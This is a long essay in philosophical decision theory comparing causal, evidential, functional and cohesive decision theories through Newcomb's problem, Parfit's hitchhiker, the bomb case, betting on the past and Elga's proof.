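Under the first assumption, all EDT agents choose the same act, and so do all CDT agents, because each theory uses facts about the population that are the same for everyone. Under both assumptions, CDT scores at least as high as any theory that leads everyone to the same act, including EDT (Theorem 2). This is because, without direct effects, the score of such a theory is the average utility of making everyone perform its act. CDT agents know these averages and choose the act with the highest one.

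Theorem 3 states that PDT scores at least as high as any other theory. Suppose 60% of people would be happy if they smoked and unhappy if they didn't, and the reverse is true of the other 40%. Let happiness be worth 1 and unhappiness 0. CDT agents, as Sjölander defines them, all smoke and average 0.6. PDT agents each do what makes them happy, so they average 1.

This victory is less impressive than it sounds. Most causal theorists would not recognise as CDT a rule that ignores what agents know about their own tastes. Lewis's formula uses the individual agent's utilities and probabilities, so an agent following it would also smoke only if it suited them. Sjölander suspects that some authors have always understood CDT this way. The first assumption also lets each PDT agent know exactly what every act would yield. An agent who always picks the most profitable act cannot do better by choosing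 differently, as long as the theory has no effects beyond the agent's choices.

### How much the forecast depends on the theory

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption. A predictor who can detect an agent's theory, or its traces in body language or neural activity, puts money in the box because of that theory. The theory then affects the agent's wealth other than through the agent's act, so neither theorem applies.

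Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one. The score of a theory *d* is

E(U(*d*)) = *x* × P(two-boxing under *d*) + *z* × (1 − P(forecast of two-boxing under *d*))

CDT and PDT agents take both boxes. EDT agents take one if the predictor's forecasts are well enough correlated with people's choices. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor would forecast two-boxing if everyone followed CDT, minus the probability if everyone followed EDT. Subtracting one score from the other gives

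E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = *x* − *z*Δ

So CDT beats EDT when Δ is below *x*/*z*, which is 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 with the usual sums.

| Effect of the theory on the forecast, Δ | Better theory | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CDT | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | Neither | $0 |
| 0.5 | EDT | $499,000 |
| 0.98 | EDT | $979,000 |

The last row is the standard problem, where the probability of a two-boxing forecast is 0.99 under CDT and 0.01 under EDT.

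Δ can be small even when the predictor is accurate. Suppose the predictor relies entirely on age, sex and education, which closely correlate with how people choose, and forecasts one-boxing for half the population. If the policy-maker imposes a theory on everyone without changing those traits, the forecasts stay the same. People then average $500,000 if everyone follows EDT and takes one box, and $501,000 if everyone follows CDT and takes both.

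An evidentialist can fairly object to this result. EDT agents take one box here only because they rely on a correlation that the policy has destroyed. If they knew that everyone now followed the same theory and that the forecasts had not changed, their choice would give them no evidence about what is in the box, and EDT would recommend taking both. EDT loses because its agents rely on an assumption that fits the old population but are judged in the new one.

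A theory that leaves some choices to chance may do better than both. If it recommends two-boxing with probability *p*, agents who follow it gain from a higher *p* until the extra risk of a two-boxing forecast outweighs the extra chance of collecting $1,000. Sjölander shows that the best intermediate value is where the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises at the rate *x*/*z*. In an extreme case, the predictor forecasts two-boxing only when *p* is above one half. Agents who decide by tossing a fair coin then always find the million and average $1,000,500, compared with $1,000,000 for agents who always one-box.

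### Predictions beyond the theory's reach

The forecast in Newcomb's problem need not be recent. Suppose the predictor made it before the agent was born, from the parents' DNA. People whose genes lead them to take one box will still be richer on average, but no theory the agent adopts can affect the forecast. Greene accepts this limit. An experiment that varied the forecast would test whatever produces agents rather than an agent's rationality. With the forecast fixed, an agent whose theory recommends taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, just as Susan does better with a theory that recommends smoking.

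An agent may not know whether the predictor examined it before or after it adopted a theory. Let *r* be the probability that the examination came after. Adopting a one-boxing theory gains $979,000 in that case and loses $1,000 otherwise, so its average advantage is 979,000*r* − 1,000(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is above about 0.00102.

Ordinary forecasts pose a harder difficulty for Greene, who starts the experiment when a decision theory can be adopted. People can change decision theories at any age, including on the Monday when the psychologist offers them the bill. A theory adopted that Monday has no effect on a deposit made the previous Friday. To favour one-boxing, Greene must start the experiment before Friday, and a causal theorist can ask why an opportunity that has passed should determine what is rational now. This objection resembles Greene's own complaint that Gauthier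 left the time of evaluation open.

Evolution is one way to choose a starting point, since agents have their inherited ways of choosing from the beginning. Topper (2020) placed FDT, which also recommends one-boxing, in an evolutionary environment where it competes against other theories. Such a contest could favour one-boxers. If they start as 1% of a population, everyone plays the standard problem once, and the number of offspring is proportional to winnings, the average one-boxer has 90 times as many offspring as the average two-boxer. The one-boxers' share then rises to about 48% after one generation and 99% after two.

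This depends on the predictor responding to the inherited trait. If it instead fills half the boxes at random, two-boxers average $501,000 and one-boxers $500,000, so two-boxers slowly take over, though starting from 1% of the population they would need about 2,300 generations to reach half. Natural selection can therefore favour either choice. As with Parfit's demon, reproductive success might explain why people hold a theory without making its advice correct.

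### The policy-maker and the agent

Sjölander's score includes every effect of imposing a theory, even those that have nothing to do with its advice. Sjölander gives the example of CDT making people excessively introspective and so less happy. This would give a policy-maker good reason not to teach CDT, but it wouldn't help a causal theorist decide which box to take.

What is best for everyone to adopt can also differ from what is best for one person to adopt. In the example of the two partners, a policy that makes everyone trustworthy gives each person 3, while one that makes everyone untrustworthy gives each 1. But if nobody can read anyone else's intentions, one person who becomes untrustworthy while the others stay trustworthy gets 4. Gauthier's argument for trustworthiness depends on people being translucent, but a policy-maker has reason to make everyone trustworthy even if they are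 not. Sjölander models agents as acting independently and leaves interactions like this for future work.

In Newcomb's problem, each player's winnings don't depend on what other players do, so this conflict does not arise. If the predictor responds to people's theories, a person who adopts a one-boxing theory early enough gains as much on average as they would if everyone else did too. But the policy-maker can still influence the prediction, while an agent already facing the boxes cannot.

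## Judging the rule an agent computes, or its policy as seen in advance

Someone who first learns of the predictor on reaching the boxes cannot acquire a profitable disposition in time. Cohesive decision theory and functional decision theory (FDT) can still recommend taking one box, because neither requires anyone to have caused the disposition. Cohesive decision theory evaluates whole policies using the agent's initial beliefs, while FDT evaluates the possible outputs of the rule the agent computes.

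### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Accepting any single piece makes no difference to whether she accepts infinitely many, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking it. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9, whereas refusing them all would have given her 0.

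Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, blamed the result on Eve's inability to bind herself to stop. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, answers that an Eve who could bind herself would face a different decision problem, so her success in that problem wouldn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in this one. He describes a rule that avoids the disaster without any binding, which is that an agent should do whatever they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able to.

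More exactly, the agent ranks policies, which Meacham calls comprehensive strategies. A policy *S* picks an act for every combination of beliefs, desires and options the agent might have. Its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(*S*) = Σ ic(*w* : *S*) × iu(*w*)

The sum runs over possible worlds *w*. ic(*w* : *S*) is the agent's initial probability for *w* if they follow *S*, and iu(*w*) is the initial utility of *w*. The colon means "if", in either EDT's sense or CDT's. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and performs the act that policy prescribes for the present situation.

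The rule lets people act on what they have learned, since a policy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. It uses initial beliefs only to rank the policies. Meacham prefers to interpret these as the beliefs the agent ought to have with no evidence, because the beliefs a person happened to start life with seem an arbitrary standard.

One objection to the rule is that it is not reasonable to defer to beliefs one no longer holds. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, the objector is assuming the standard theory. He would rather judge the rule by whether its verdicts are intuitively correct, and he admits that some are not. The evidential version tells people to leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million. Both versions can also tell an alcoholic to go to a bar she enjoys, because the best policy is to go and not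 drink, even though she expects that she would drink.

Greene objects that the theory can't handle both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. The evidential version would advise against harmless smoking, so he thinks the colon must be read causally. But then the best policy depends on whether the prediction has already been made, and an agent with no evidence doesn't know the date.

Suppose the agent spreads their initial probability evenly over 30,000 days of life. A one-boxing policy is better only if the probability that the prediction is still to come exceeds about 0.00102, or about 31 days out of 30,000. The theory would therefore recommend two boxes if the predictor examined the agent on the twentieth day of life, and one box if the examination came on the fortieth. In both cases, a one-boxing theory adopted before the examination would have made the agent richer. Greene also doubts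 that dates have any definite probability without evidence. He suggests that FDT might avoid the problem because it relies on logical relations instead of causes and times.

### A different output from the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare an agent and a predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. Their displays *subjunctively depend* on the same mathematical function. If both calculators are pink, their colours have no such connection, since one owner could have bought a green calculator without changing the colour of the other.

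A predictor with an accurate model of an agent is like the second calculator. An FDT agent therefore imagines a different output from their own decision function, changes everything that depends on this output, and leaves the rest alone. The agent chooses the act *a* that maximises

E[payoff | do(F(*x*) = *a*)]

Here F is the agent's decision function and *x* is its input, including what the agent has observed. A CDT agent uses an observation to rule out possibilities, while an FDT agent uses it to select which output of F to vary and may still consider worlds in which the observation never occurs.

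In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent takes one box because changing its decision function's output also changes the probable forecast. An agent who reasons this way will be nearly certain that the opaque box is full, but it still leaves the other box. To evaluate taking both, it has to suppose that the function had a different output, in which case the predictor would probably have left the opaque box empty.

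In the smoking lesion case, whether an agent gets cancer doesn't depend on the output of her decision function, so an FDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares show how this differs from Newcomb's problem by imagining a causal decision theorist who can sign binding commitments in advance. She would be eager to commit to one-boxing before the prediction is made, but would see no point in committing not to smoke.

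### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent cares only about survival and money, and considers dying as bad as losing $1,000,000. The agent has now reached the city.

CDT recommends not paying, because the rescue is over and paying can't help cause it. EDT agrees. In the desert, paying would have been evidence of a rescue, but the agent now knows the rescue happened, so paying would only lose them $1,000. Followers of either theory can foresee this while still in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

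| What the agent would do in the city | If rescued | If left in the desert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 (99%) | −$1,000,000 (1%) | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | $0 (1%) | −$1,000,000 (99%) | −$990,000 |

An FDT agent still compares these averages after arriving, and so it pays. It compares them because the driver's judgement depended on what the agent's function outputs for someone in the city.

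Adding $1,001,000 to every payoff in the table turns it into Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Yet many people would pay the driver in the first problem and take both boxes in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people focus on death in one story and a pile of money in the other, and that cheating a rescuer also seems immoral. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. A two-boxer can use the same equivalence to argue that paying seems rational only because we fail to imagine an agent who is indifferent to broken promises.

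Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, suggests changing what agents want instead of how they choose. A causal theorist who minded breaking a promise more than losing $1,000 would pay the driver, and the driver could see that they would. This explains why honest people do well in the desert, but it doesn't help the selfish agent in the example.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to pay if they could. They add that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to act as though one had. Parfit's threat-ignoring islander is a counterexample to this second claim for anyone who shares Parfit's verdict. The argument therefore persuades only people who already judge an act by the value of the policy behind it.

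### Supposing something impossible

A function's output for a given input is logically necessary. If an agent's function outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

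In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Schwarz points out that FDT agents who reasoned as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction would conclude that, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. He adds that if an agent supposes the function has a different output but remains certain of elementary arithmetic, its probabilities no longer obey the usual laws. He also says it is unclear whether the function's outputs for *other* decision problems should stay the same. If they can change too, an agent might choose an act in this problem because a different act would have good results in another.

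Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This only partly answers the worry, because the mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent must be able to suppose a different output even when it is sure of the actual one. Soares and Fallenstein give a better example in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Internet encryption would fail if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. That claim would still seem true even if someone proved that some of these problems are hard to solve.

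One could try to avoid impossible suppositions. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A* in this problem", which could have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, that agents should imagine having a different decision function. They object that the predictor modelled the agent's actual function. For the prediction to match the act, the agent must also imagine that everyone who models the actual function gets the replacement's output, which is again impossible.

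### Graphs and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein try to make counterpossibles precise using a prisoner's dilemma between two identical, deterministic agents. An agent gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

Their first method adds the algorithm itself to a causal graph.

```
            algorithm
            /       \
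           v         v
   agent's act   opponent's act
            \       /
             v     v
             payoff
```

The agent sets the algorithm's output to each act in turn and traces the effects through the graph. Cooperation yields 2 and defection yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

The graph is hard to draw because the agent has to recognise its own algorithm even in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. It also has to recognise imperfect copies. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating then yields 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. An agent that searched only for exact copies would miss the connection, treat the opponent's act as fixed, and defect. Soares and Fallenstein also have no general rule for how changing one algorithm's output should affect other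 algorithms that resemble it or contain a rough model of it.

Their other method needs no graph. It treats the whole environment as an algorithm and searches for proofs from the standard axioms of arithmetic:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome in turn, go through the acts and look for a proof that if the agent's algorithm outputs this act, this outcome results.
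3. Choose the first act for which such a proof exists.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the search finds no proof that either act yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2. The proofs account for copies of the agent wherever they are, so nobody has to locate them first. No computer could carry out the method in full, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein intend it as a definition of the best act, not a practical program. The method also requires certainty about outcomes, so it can't handle chance.

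The method has a more serious fault when it evaluates another agent's options. Suppose a machine always outputs "low", and the outputs "high", "medium" and "low" would yield 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the machine doesn't output "medium". In logic, an if-then statement with a false "if" part is true whatever follows, so one can also prove that if the machine outputs "medium", the payoff is 3. If the search reaches "medium" before "high", the method selects "medium" as the best option.

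The method avoids this problem when an algorithm uses it to evaluate its own options. If there were a proof that the algorithm won't choose a certain act, there would also be a proof that this act leads to the best outcome. The algorithm would then have to choose that act, contradicting the first proof, or choose another act that provably leads to the best outcome. So a misleading proof can't make it choose an act with a worse outcome. But comparing decision theories also requires considering what a CDT agent would have gained by choosing differently, and the method remains unreliable for other agents' options.

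### The bomb in the left box

Even with a complete account of counterpossibles, a critic could deny that they matter to someone who already knows the outcome of each act. In an example that Yudkowsky and Soares accept, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to withhold information that would cost the victim $1,000,000, but only if she predicts that the victim will pay. She wrongly predicts that 0.09% of those who would refuse will pay. People who would pay always lose $1,000, while people who would refuse lose $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the demand and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the agent would pay.

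Schwarz thinks it is insane to refuse a blackmailer who wants only $1, because the letter has already arrived and the victim can't change that. He notes that FDT evaluates refusal mainly by what happens in worlds where no letter arrives and the victim has nothing to refuse.

MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right box. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and you will never face another predictor.

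Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing $1 trillion.

| Choice on seeing the bomb | Average loss, judged in advance | Loss once you have seen the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10⁻²⁴ × $1 trillion = a trillionth of a dollar | $1 trillion |
| Right | $100 | $100 |

People who would take the left box almost always find it empty and pay nothing. FDT therefore recommends the left box, even to someone looking at the bomb, as long as the predictor's error rate is below about one in ten billion. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT violates a principle that MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy. Under this principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of the outcome of every act should choose the act with the best outcome.

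Abram Demski, a defender of FDT, replies that the person facing the bomb is like a gambler who made a good bet, with a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, and lost. Demski thinks anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across everything that might happen along the way. The description of Bomb gives an error rate, so it already covers the far more common cases in which the left box is empty.

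The bomb case differs from gambling because a gambler who has lost can't take back the stake, while someone looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live. A defender of FDT will say that the predictor would have put the bomb there for anyone it foresaw paying. That is a good reason to have been someone who takes the left box, but it doesn't show that taking it now would achieve anything.

MacAskill also doubts that we should value acts by earlier probabilities. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. You should obviously choose hummus, even though avocado is the better choice by your earlier probabilities. Demski answers that we should use the earlier probabilities to rank policies, and that the best policy was always to take whichever sandwich you turned out to like. This answers the sandwich example but not the bomb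 example, because "pay $100 if you see a bomb" was also an available policy, and it ranks lower by the earlier probabilities.

Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box. In that case, the bomb you see results from a prediction error unrelated to how you respond to bombs, and evaluating policies in advance also favours paying $100. If the simulation did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about what happens to themselves, and not to their copies, could reason that going left is harmless if they are the simulation and fatal if they are not, so they should go right. Though sympathetic to evaluating policies in advance, this participant granted that the approach can't represent that kind of selfishness,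 and that people plausibly have it.

### Which cases to count

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents get more utility, at least in "fair" problems, where outcomes depend only on what agents choose or would choose. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. CDT followers do far better among people who have received a blackmail letter, but FDT followers often do better on average among everyone who might receive one, because they receive fewer. Schwarz concedes the second comparison but prefers to test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they arose, though he admits that he can't prove his test is the right one. MacAskill similarly complains that FDT's defenders are ranking procedures for choosing, whereas CDT and EDT are criteria of right choice.

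FDT can also take into account more than the effects of one's own disposition. In an example of Schwarz's, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended childlessness, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having children, even though he can't affect his own birth. A reader objected that the case is contradictory if father and son are certain to choose alike, since every earlier generation must have reasoned the same way, and that FDT agents do better if father and son are only likely to choose alike. Schwarz replied that he had meant the second version and saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better there. He and the reader may be averaging over different groups. Among people who exist, those who follow FDT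 are more miserable, and they do better only if never being born counts as a loss.

### When the predictor uses another method

The calculations for FDT assume that the forecast depends on the agent's function. MacAskill points out that a predictor can do well without modelling anyone's reasoning. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might base its forecast only on where people come from. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the original appeal of one-boxing had nothing to do with how the predictor works.

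Demski is willing to accept two-boxing in some of these cases. If changing the agent's rule would leave the forecast as it was, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. But Demski also thinks the connection between the rule and the forecast might be partly logical. If a fairy tale that some Scots read as children shapes their reasoning, supposing that one of them reasons differently may mean supposing that the others do too. An account of counterpossibles should settle how many others would have to change.

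The method of prediction can also vary by degrees. Suppose a physical condition causes people to one-box and also directly causes money to appear in their box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If a simple creature instead checks for the condition and puts the money in, the case begins to look like prediction, and if the creature is sophisticated enough, FDT recommends taking one box. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change somewhere in this series should reverse which choice is rational. Demski responds that every theory has such tipping points, since a slight change in probability can also reverse CDT's ranking of two acts. This reply is good if dependence comes in degrees, as it did with the opponent who copied the agent 80% of the time, but weaker if a process either computes the agent's function or doesn't.

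MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical process computes. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It computes the negative of each sum if the sign means what it means here, but the same function as ours if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers. The physical process is the same on both interpretations. Whether the predictor's simulation computes *your* function could likewise depend on how one reads its symbols, and FDT's advice would then depend on an arbitrary choice.

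Demski agrees that this is a big challenge, but thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for example to say which organisms are suffering. He adds that the probabilities in a decision problem are already subjective, and that judgements about logical dependence might be too. In that case, two people who agree on every physical fact about a predictor could still disagree about whether an FDT agent should take one box.

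## What to hold fixed when the choice is supposed different

An FDT agent has to suppose that a function gives an output it does not give, which is logically impossible. A CDT agent supposes only that it acts differently, which seems less demanding but also requires other changes if the laws of nature are deterministic. In that case, the laws and the complete state of the world at any past time together settle everything that happens afterwards, so a different act would require different laws or a different past.

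Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, presents this as a puzzle about blinking. You did not blink a moment ago, and three claims about what would have happened if you had are all plausible:

1. The distant past would have been exactly as it was.
2. The actual laws of nature would still have held.
3. Whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true.

If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws together imply that you did not blink. By the third claim, it follows that if you had blinked, you would not have blinked, so the claims cannot all be true. Lewis rejected the second. Overriding the act at the moment of choice does the same, since it breaks a law to change the act. Dorr rejects the first. Most decisions come out the same whichever of these two claims is rejected, so critics of CDT have looked for bets that depend on the distant past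 or on the laws themselves.

### Letting the forecast change with the choice

When we suppose a different choice in ordinary English, we sometimes suppose a different recent past too. Dorr borrows an example from Frank Jackson about someone at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement. This person can truly say both "If I had jumped, I would have been killed" and "If I had jumped, it would have been because someone had put up a safety net". The second sentence is a backtracking counterfactual, in which the past differs in a way that leads naturally to the jump.

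Terence Horgan applied this reading to Newcomb's problem in 1981. If I were to take one box, the predictor would have forecast that, and the million would be there. If I were to take both, the predictor would have forecast that, and the opaque box would be empty. On this reading, Stalnaker's formula gives each act the same value as EDT does. So one-boxing can win even when we ask only what a single act would have yielded.

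Horgan argued for this reading on the grounds that the agent is nearly certain the forecast will match the choice. The causal theorist tells a one-boxer what two-boxing would have paid by describing a world in which the forecast was wrong, but the agent is nearly certain that it was right. The causal theorist usually replies that the contents of the box are already settled. By 1985 Horgan had concluded that the two sides were in a stalemate. The one-boxer's defence assumes that the probable match between forecast and choice should guide the agent, the two-boxer's assumes that the settled contents should, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

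A footnote in *Causal Decision Theory is false* objects that a theory using backtracking counterfactuals would not deserve to be called causal. This is a fair point about names, but it gives a one-boxer no reason to prefer the causal reading. The override settles the matter by stipulating that the change comes after the forecast, but someone who wonders "What would I have got if I had taken one box?" may not have meant a change at that point.

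### Bets that only a broken law could win

Sandgren and Williamson describe Simone, who believes in determinism and is 99% confident of a proposition H about the past. She is offered a bet that wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if it is false. She also knows that H and the laws of nature together imply that she will not accept. She can't change the past, so under CDT, accepting is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90. But if she accepts, H is false and she loses $10, unless a law of nature is broken.

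Deliberation could weaken a causal theorist's reason to accept, since the more inclined she is to accept, the less probable H becomes. On James Joyce's account of deliberation, she ends up indifferent between the two options, but only once her probability for H has fallen to about one in a thousand and she is about 99.9% sure that she will accept. Sandgren and Williamson still think indifference is wrong, because accepting can only cost her money.

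Ahmed's Betting on the Past removes this instability. In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy makes Suzie choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will take Bet 2. Suzie is certain that determinism is true.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
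| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Nothing Suzie does can affect what happened 10 million years ago. If *p* is her probability for P, then

U(Bet 1) = 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

U(Bet 2) = *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

CDT therefore prefers Bet 1 by $9 whatever *p* is. But P is true if Suzie takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1, so everyone who takes Bet 1 loses a dollar and everyone who takes Bet 2 gains one. Suzie knows this in advance. The paper illustrates this by redrawing the table with columns for whether the laws of nature hold over the next five minutes.

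| | The laws hold | A law is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | +$10 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 is now a bet on a miracle. Everyone who heard the case in seminars and pubs preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who insisted that CDT must somehow recommend it too.

The override at the moment of choice gives a different result. If a miracle switched someone from Bet 2 to Bet 1, their winnings would rise from $1 to $10. If it switched someone from Bet 1 to Bet 2, their loss would rise from $1 to $10. So the override favours Bet 1 by $9 in both cases, just as it favours two-boxing by $1,000. But about 1% of real two-boxers receive $1,001,000, whereas nobody ever wins $10 on Bet 1 without a miracle, so the override credits CDT for a prize that no real bettor receives.

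A causal theorist could respond that CDT doesn't apply to people whose acts are determined. Ahmed replies that chancy laws raise a similar problem. Suppose the laws make it 80% likely that a fact Q about the distant past holds if Suzie takes Bet 2, and only 20% likely if she takes Bet 1. Bet 1 now pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if not, while Bet 2 pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if not. CDT still recommends Bet 1, which loses 20 cents on average, over Bet 2, which gains 20 cents. But this version is less damaging to CDT, because one in five people who take Bet 1 win without any law being broken, and a convinced two-boxer can treat the case as another Newcomb problem.

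### Betting on the laws

A law-breaking supposition can also alter the thing an agent is betting on. Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) adapts a case of Ahmed's in which a scientist is almost certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, is true. The scientist must end a paper by endorsing or denying L, and cares only about being right. Obviously, the scientist should endorse L.

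CDT does not imply this if we use Lewis's small miracles. If L is true and the scientist is going to endorse it, then L and the past imply the endorsement, so a denial would have required a miracle. L would then have been false and the denial correct. Likewise, if L is true and the scientist is going to deny it, an endorsement would have required a miracle and so would have been wrong. The third row of this table assumes that if L is false, it would be false whatever the scientist wrote.

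| Actual situation | Endorsing L would be | Denying L would be |
|---|---|---|
| L is true, scientist will endorse it | Right | Right |
| L is true, scientist will deny it | Wrong | Wrong |
| L is false | Wrong | Right |

Denying L never does worse and sometimes does better. If the scientist is 99% confident of L, the expected utility of denial is higher by 0.01, the probability that L is false. An override comparison gives the same result for the same odd reason: the miracle that makes the scientist write a denial also makes the denial true.

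We can prevent this by marking the scientist's answer according to the laws of the actual world. Williamson and Sandgren suggest reading the bet this way, because scientists argue about the laws of this world, not the laws that would hold if they had written something else. Endorsing L then has an expected utility of 0.99 and denying it 0.01. If someone insists that the bet concerns whatever world would have resulted, Williamson and Sandgren can deny that this is a coherent decision.

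The repair doesn't help Suzie, whose bet already refers to the actual laws. It also allows bets such as one that costs $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't. Turning it down costs nothing. An agent who is 90% sure of refusing will calculate that taking the bet is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = $89, though nobody could win it. So the repair needs a separate way to handle wins that the agent knows are impossible.

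### Elga's proof

Each of these arguments addresses a particular version of CDT, so a better version might escape them. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a very large family does. The theories in this family value an option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent chooses it. The family includes EDT and Stalnaker's and Lewis's versions of CDT. They differ only in how supposing an act changes the agent's probabilities. Elga requires only that the new probabilities obey the usual laws and make the supposed act certain.

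Let D be a system of deterministic laws that you think more likely true than false. You can raise your hand or keep it down. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, implies that you raise your hand. You have the same probabilities in two problems:

- *Betting on the laws.* Raising your hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. You care only about being right, which is worth 1.
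- *Newcomb on the past.* You get a large sum *M* if H is true, whatever you do, and a small sum *T* if you keep your hand down.

In the second problem, keeping your hand down corresponds to two-boxing. You can't affect what the world was like in 1900, and keeping your hand down leaves you better off by *T* whether or not H is true.

If D is true, you raise your hand exactly when H is true, so two combinations have a probability of zero. The letters stand for the remaining probabilities, and each row adds up to 1.

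| Supposition | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You raise your hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| You keep it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The proof has four steps:

1. In the first problem, raising your hand wins if D is true, which has probability *a* on that supposition. Keeping it down wins if D is false, which has probability *d* + *f*. To recommend endorsing D, a theory needs *a* > *d* + *f*.
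2. In the second problem, raising your hand is worth *M*(*a* + *b*) and keeping it down is worth *Md* + *T*. To recommend two-boxing, a theory needs *M*(*a* + *b* − *d*) < *T*.
3. Two-boxing is supposed to be right however large *M* is and however small *T* is. That requires *a* + *b* − *d* to be zero or less, so *a* ≤ *d* − *b*.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give *d* + *f* < *a* ≤ *d* − *b*, and so *b* + *f* < 0. But probabilities can't be negative.

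For example, if D keeps a probability of 0.9 on both suppositions, then H has a probability of at least 0.9 if you raise your hand and at most 0.1 if you keep it down. With *M* = $1,000,000 and *T* = $1,000, the expected value of raising your hand is at least $799,000 higher, so the theory recommends one-boxing. If H instead keeps a probability of 0.5 on both suppositions, D has a probability of at most 0.5 on each, and the theory no longer gives you reason to endorse the laws.

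The proof also limits act-only comparisons of decision theories. No single rule for supposing a different act, whether by a miracle or in some other way, will give the causal theorist's verdict in both problems. Elga considers using different rules for different problems, holding the laws fixed for bets about laws and the past fixed for bets about the past. But he points out that nobody has said which rule to use in a problem that combines both kinds of bet.

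Elga lists other theories that escape the proof because they don't value options in this way. One is Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which gives the same answers as CDT in both problems but faces its own counterexample. Another response is that our choices really do influence the laws or the past. A theory that defines causes by their usefulness for control might imply this, and CDT would then recommend Bet 2 to Suzie. *Causal Decision Theory is false* objects that every human act would then be a cause of all the past events that determined it, and doubts that such a theory is about causation at all.

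### Discarding outcomes the agent knows to be impossible

Sandgren and Williamson keep Lewis's dependency hypotheses but add a filter. Their selective causal decision theory has three steps:

1. Discard every combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that the agent knows would break a law.
2. For each act, redistribute the agent's probability over the hypotheses that remain.
3. Choose the act with the highest expected utility by these new probabilities.

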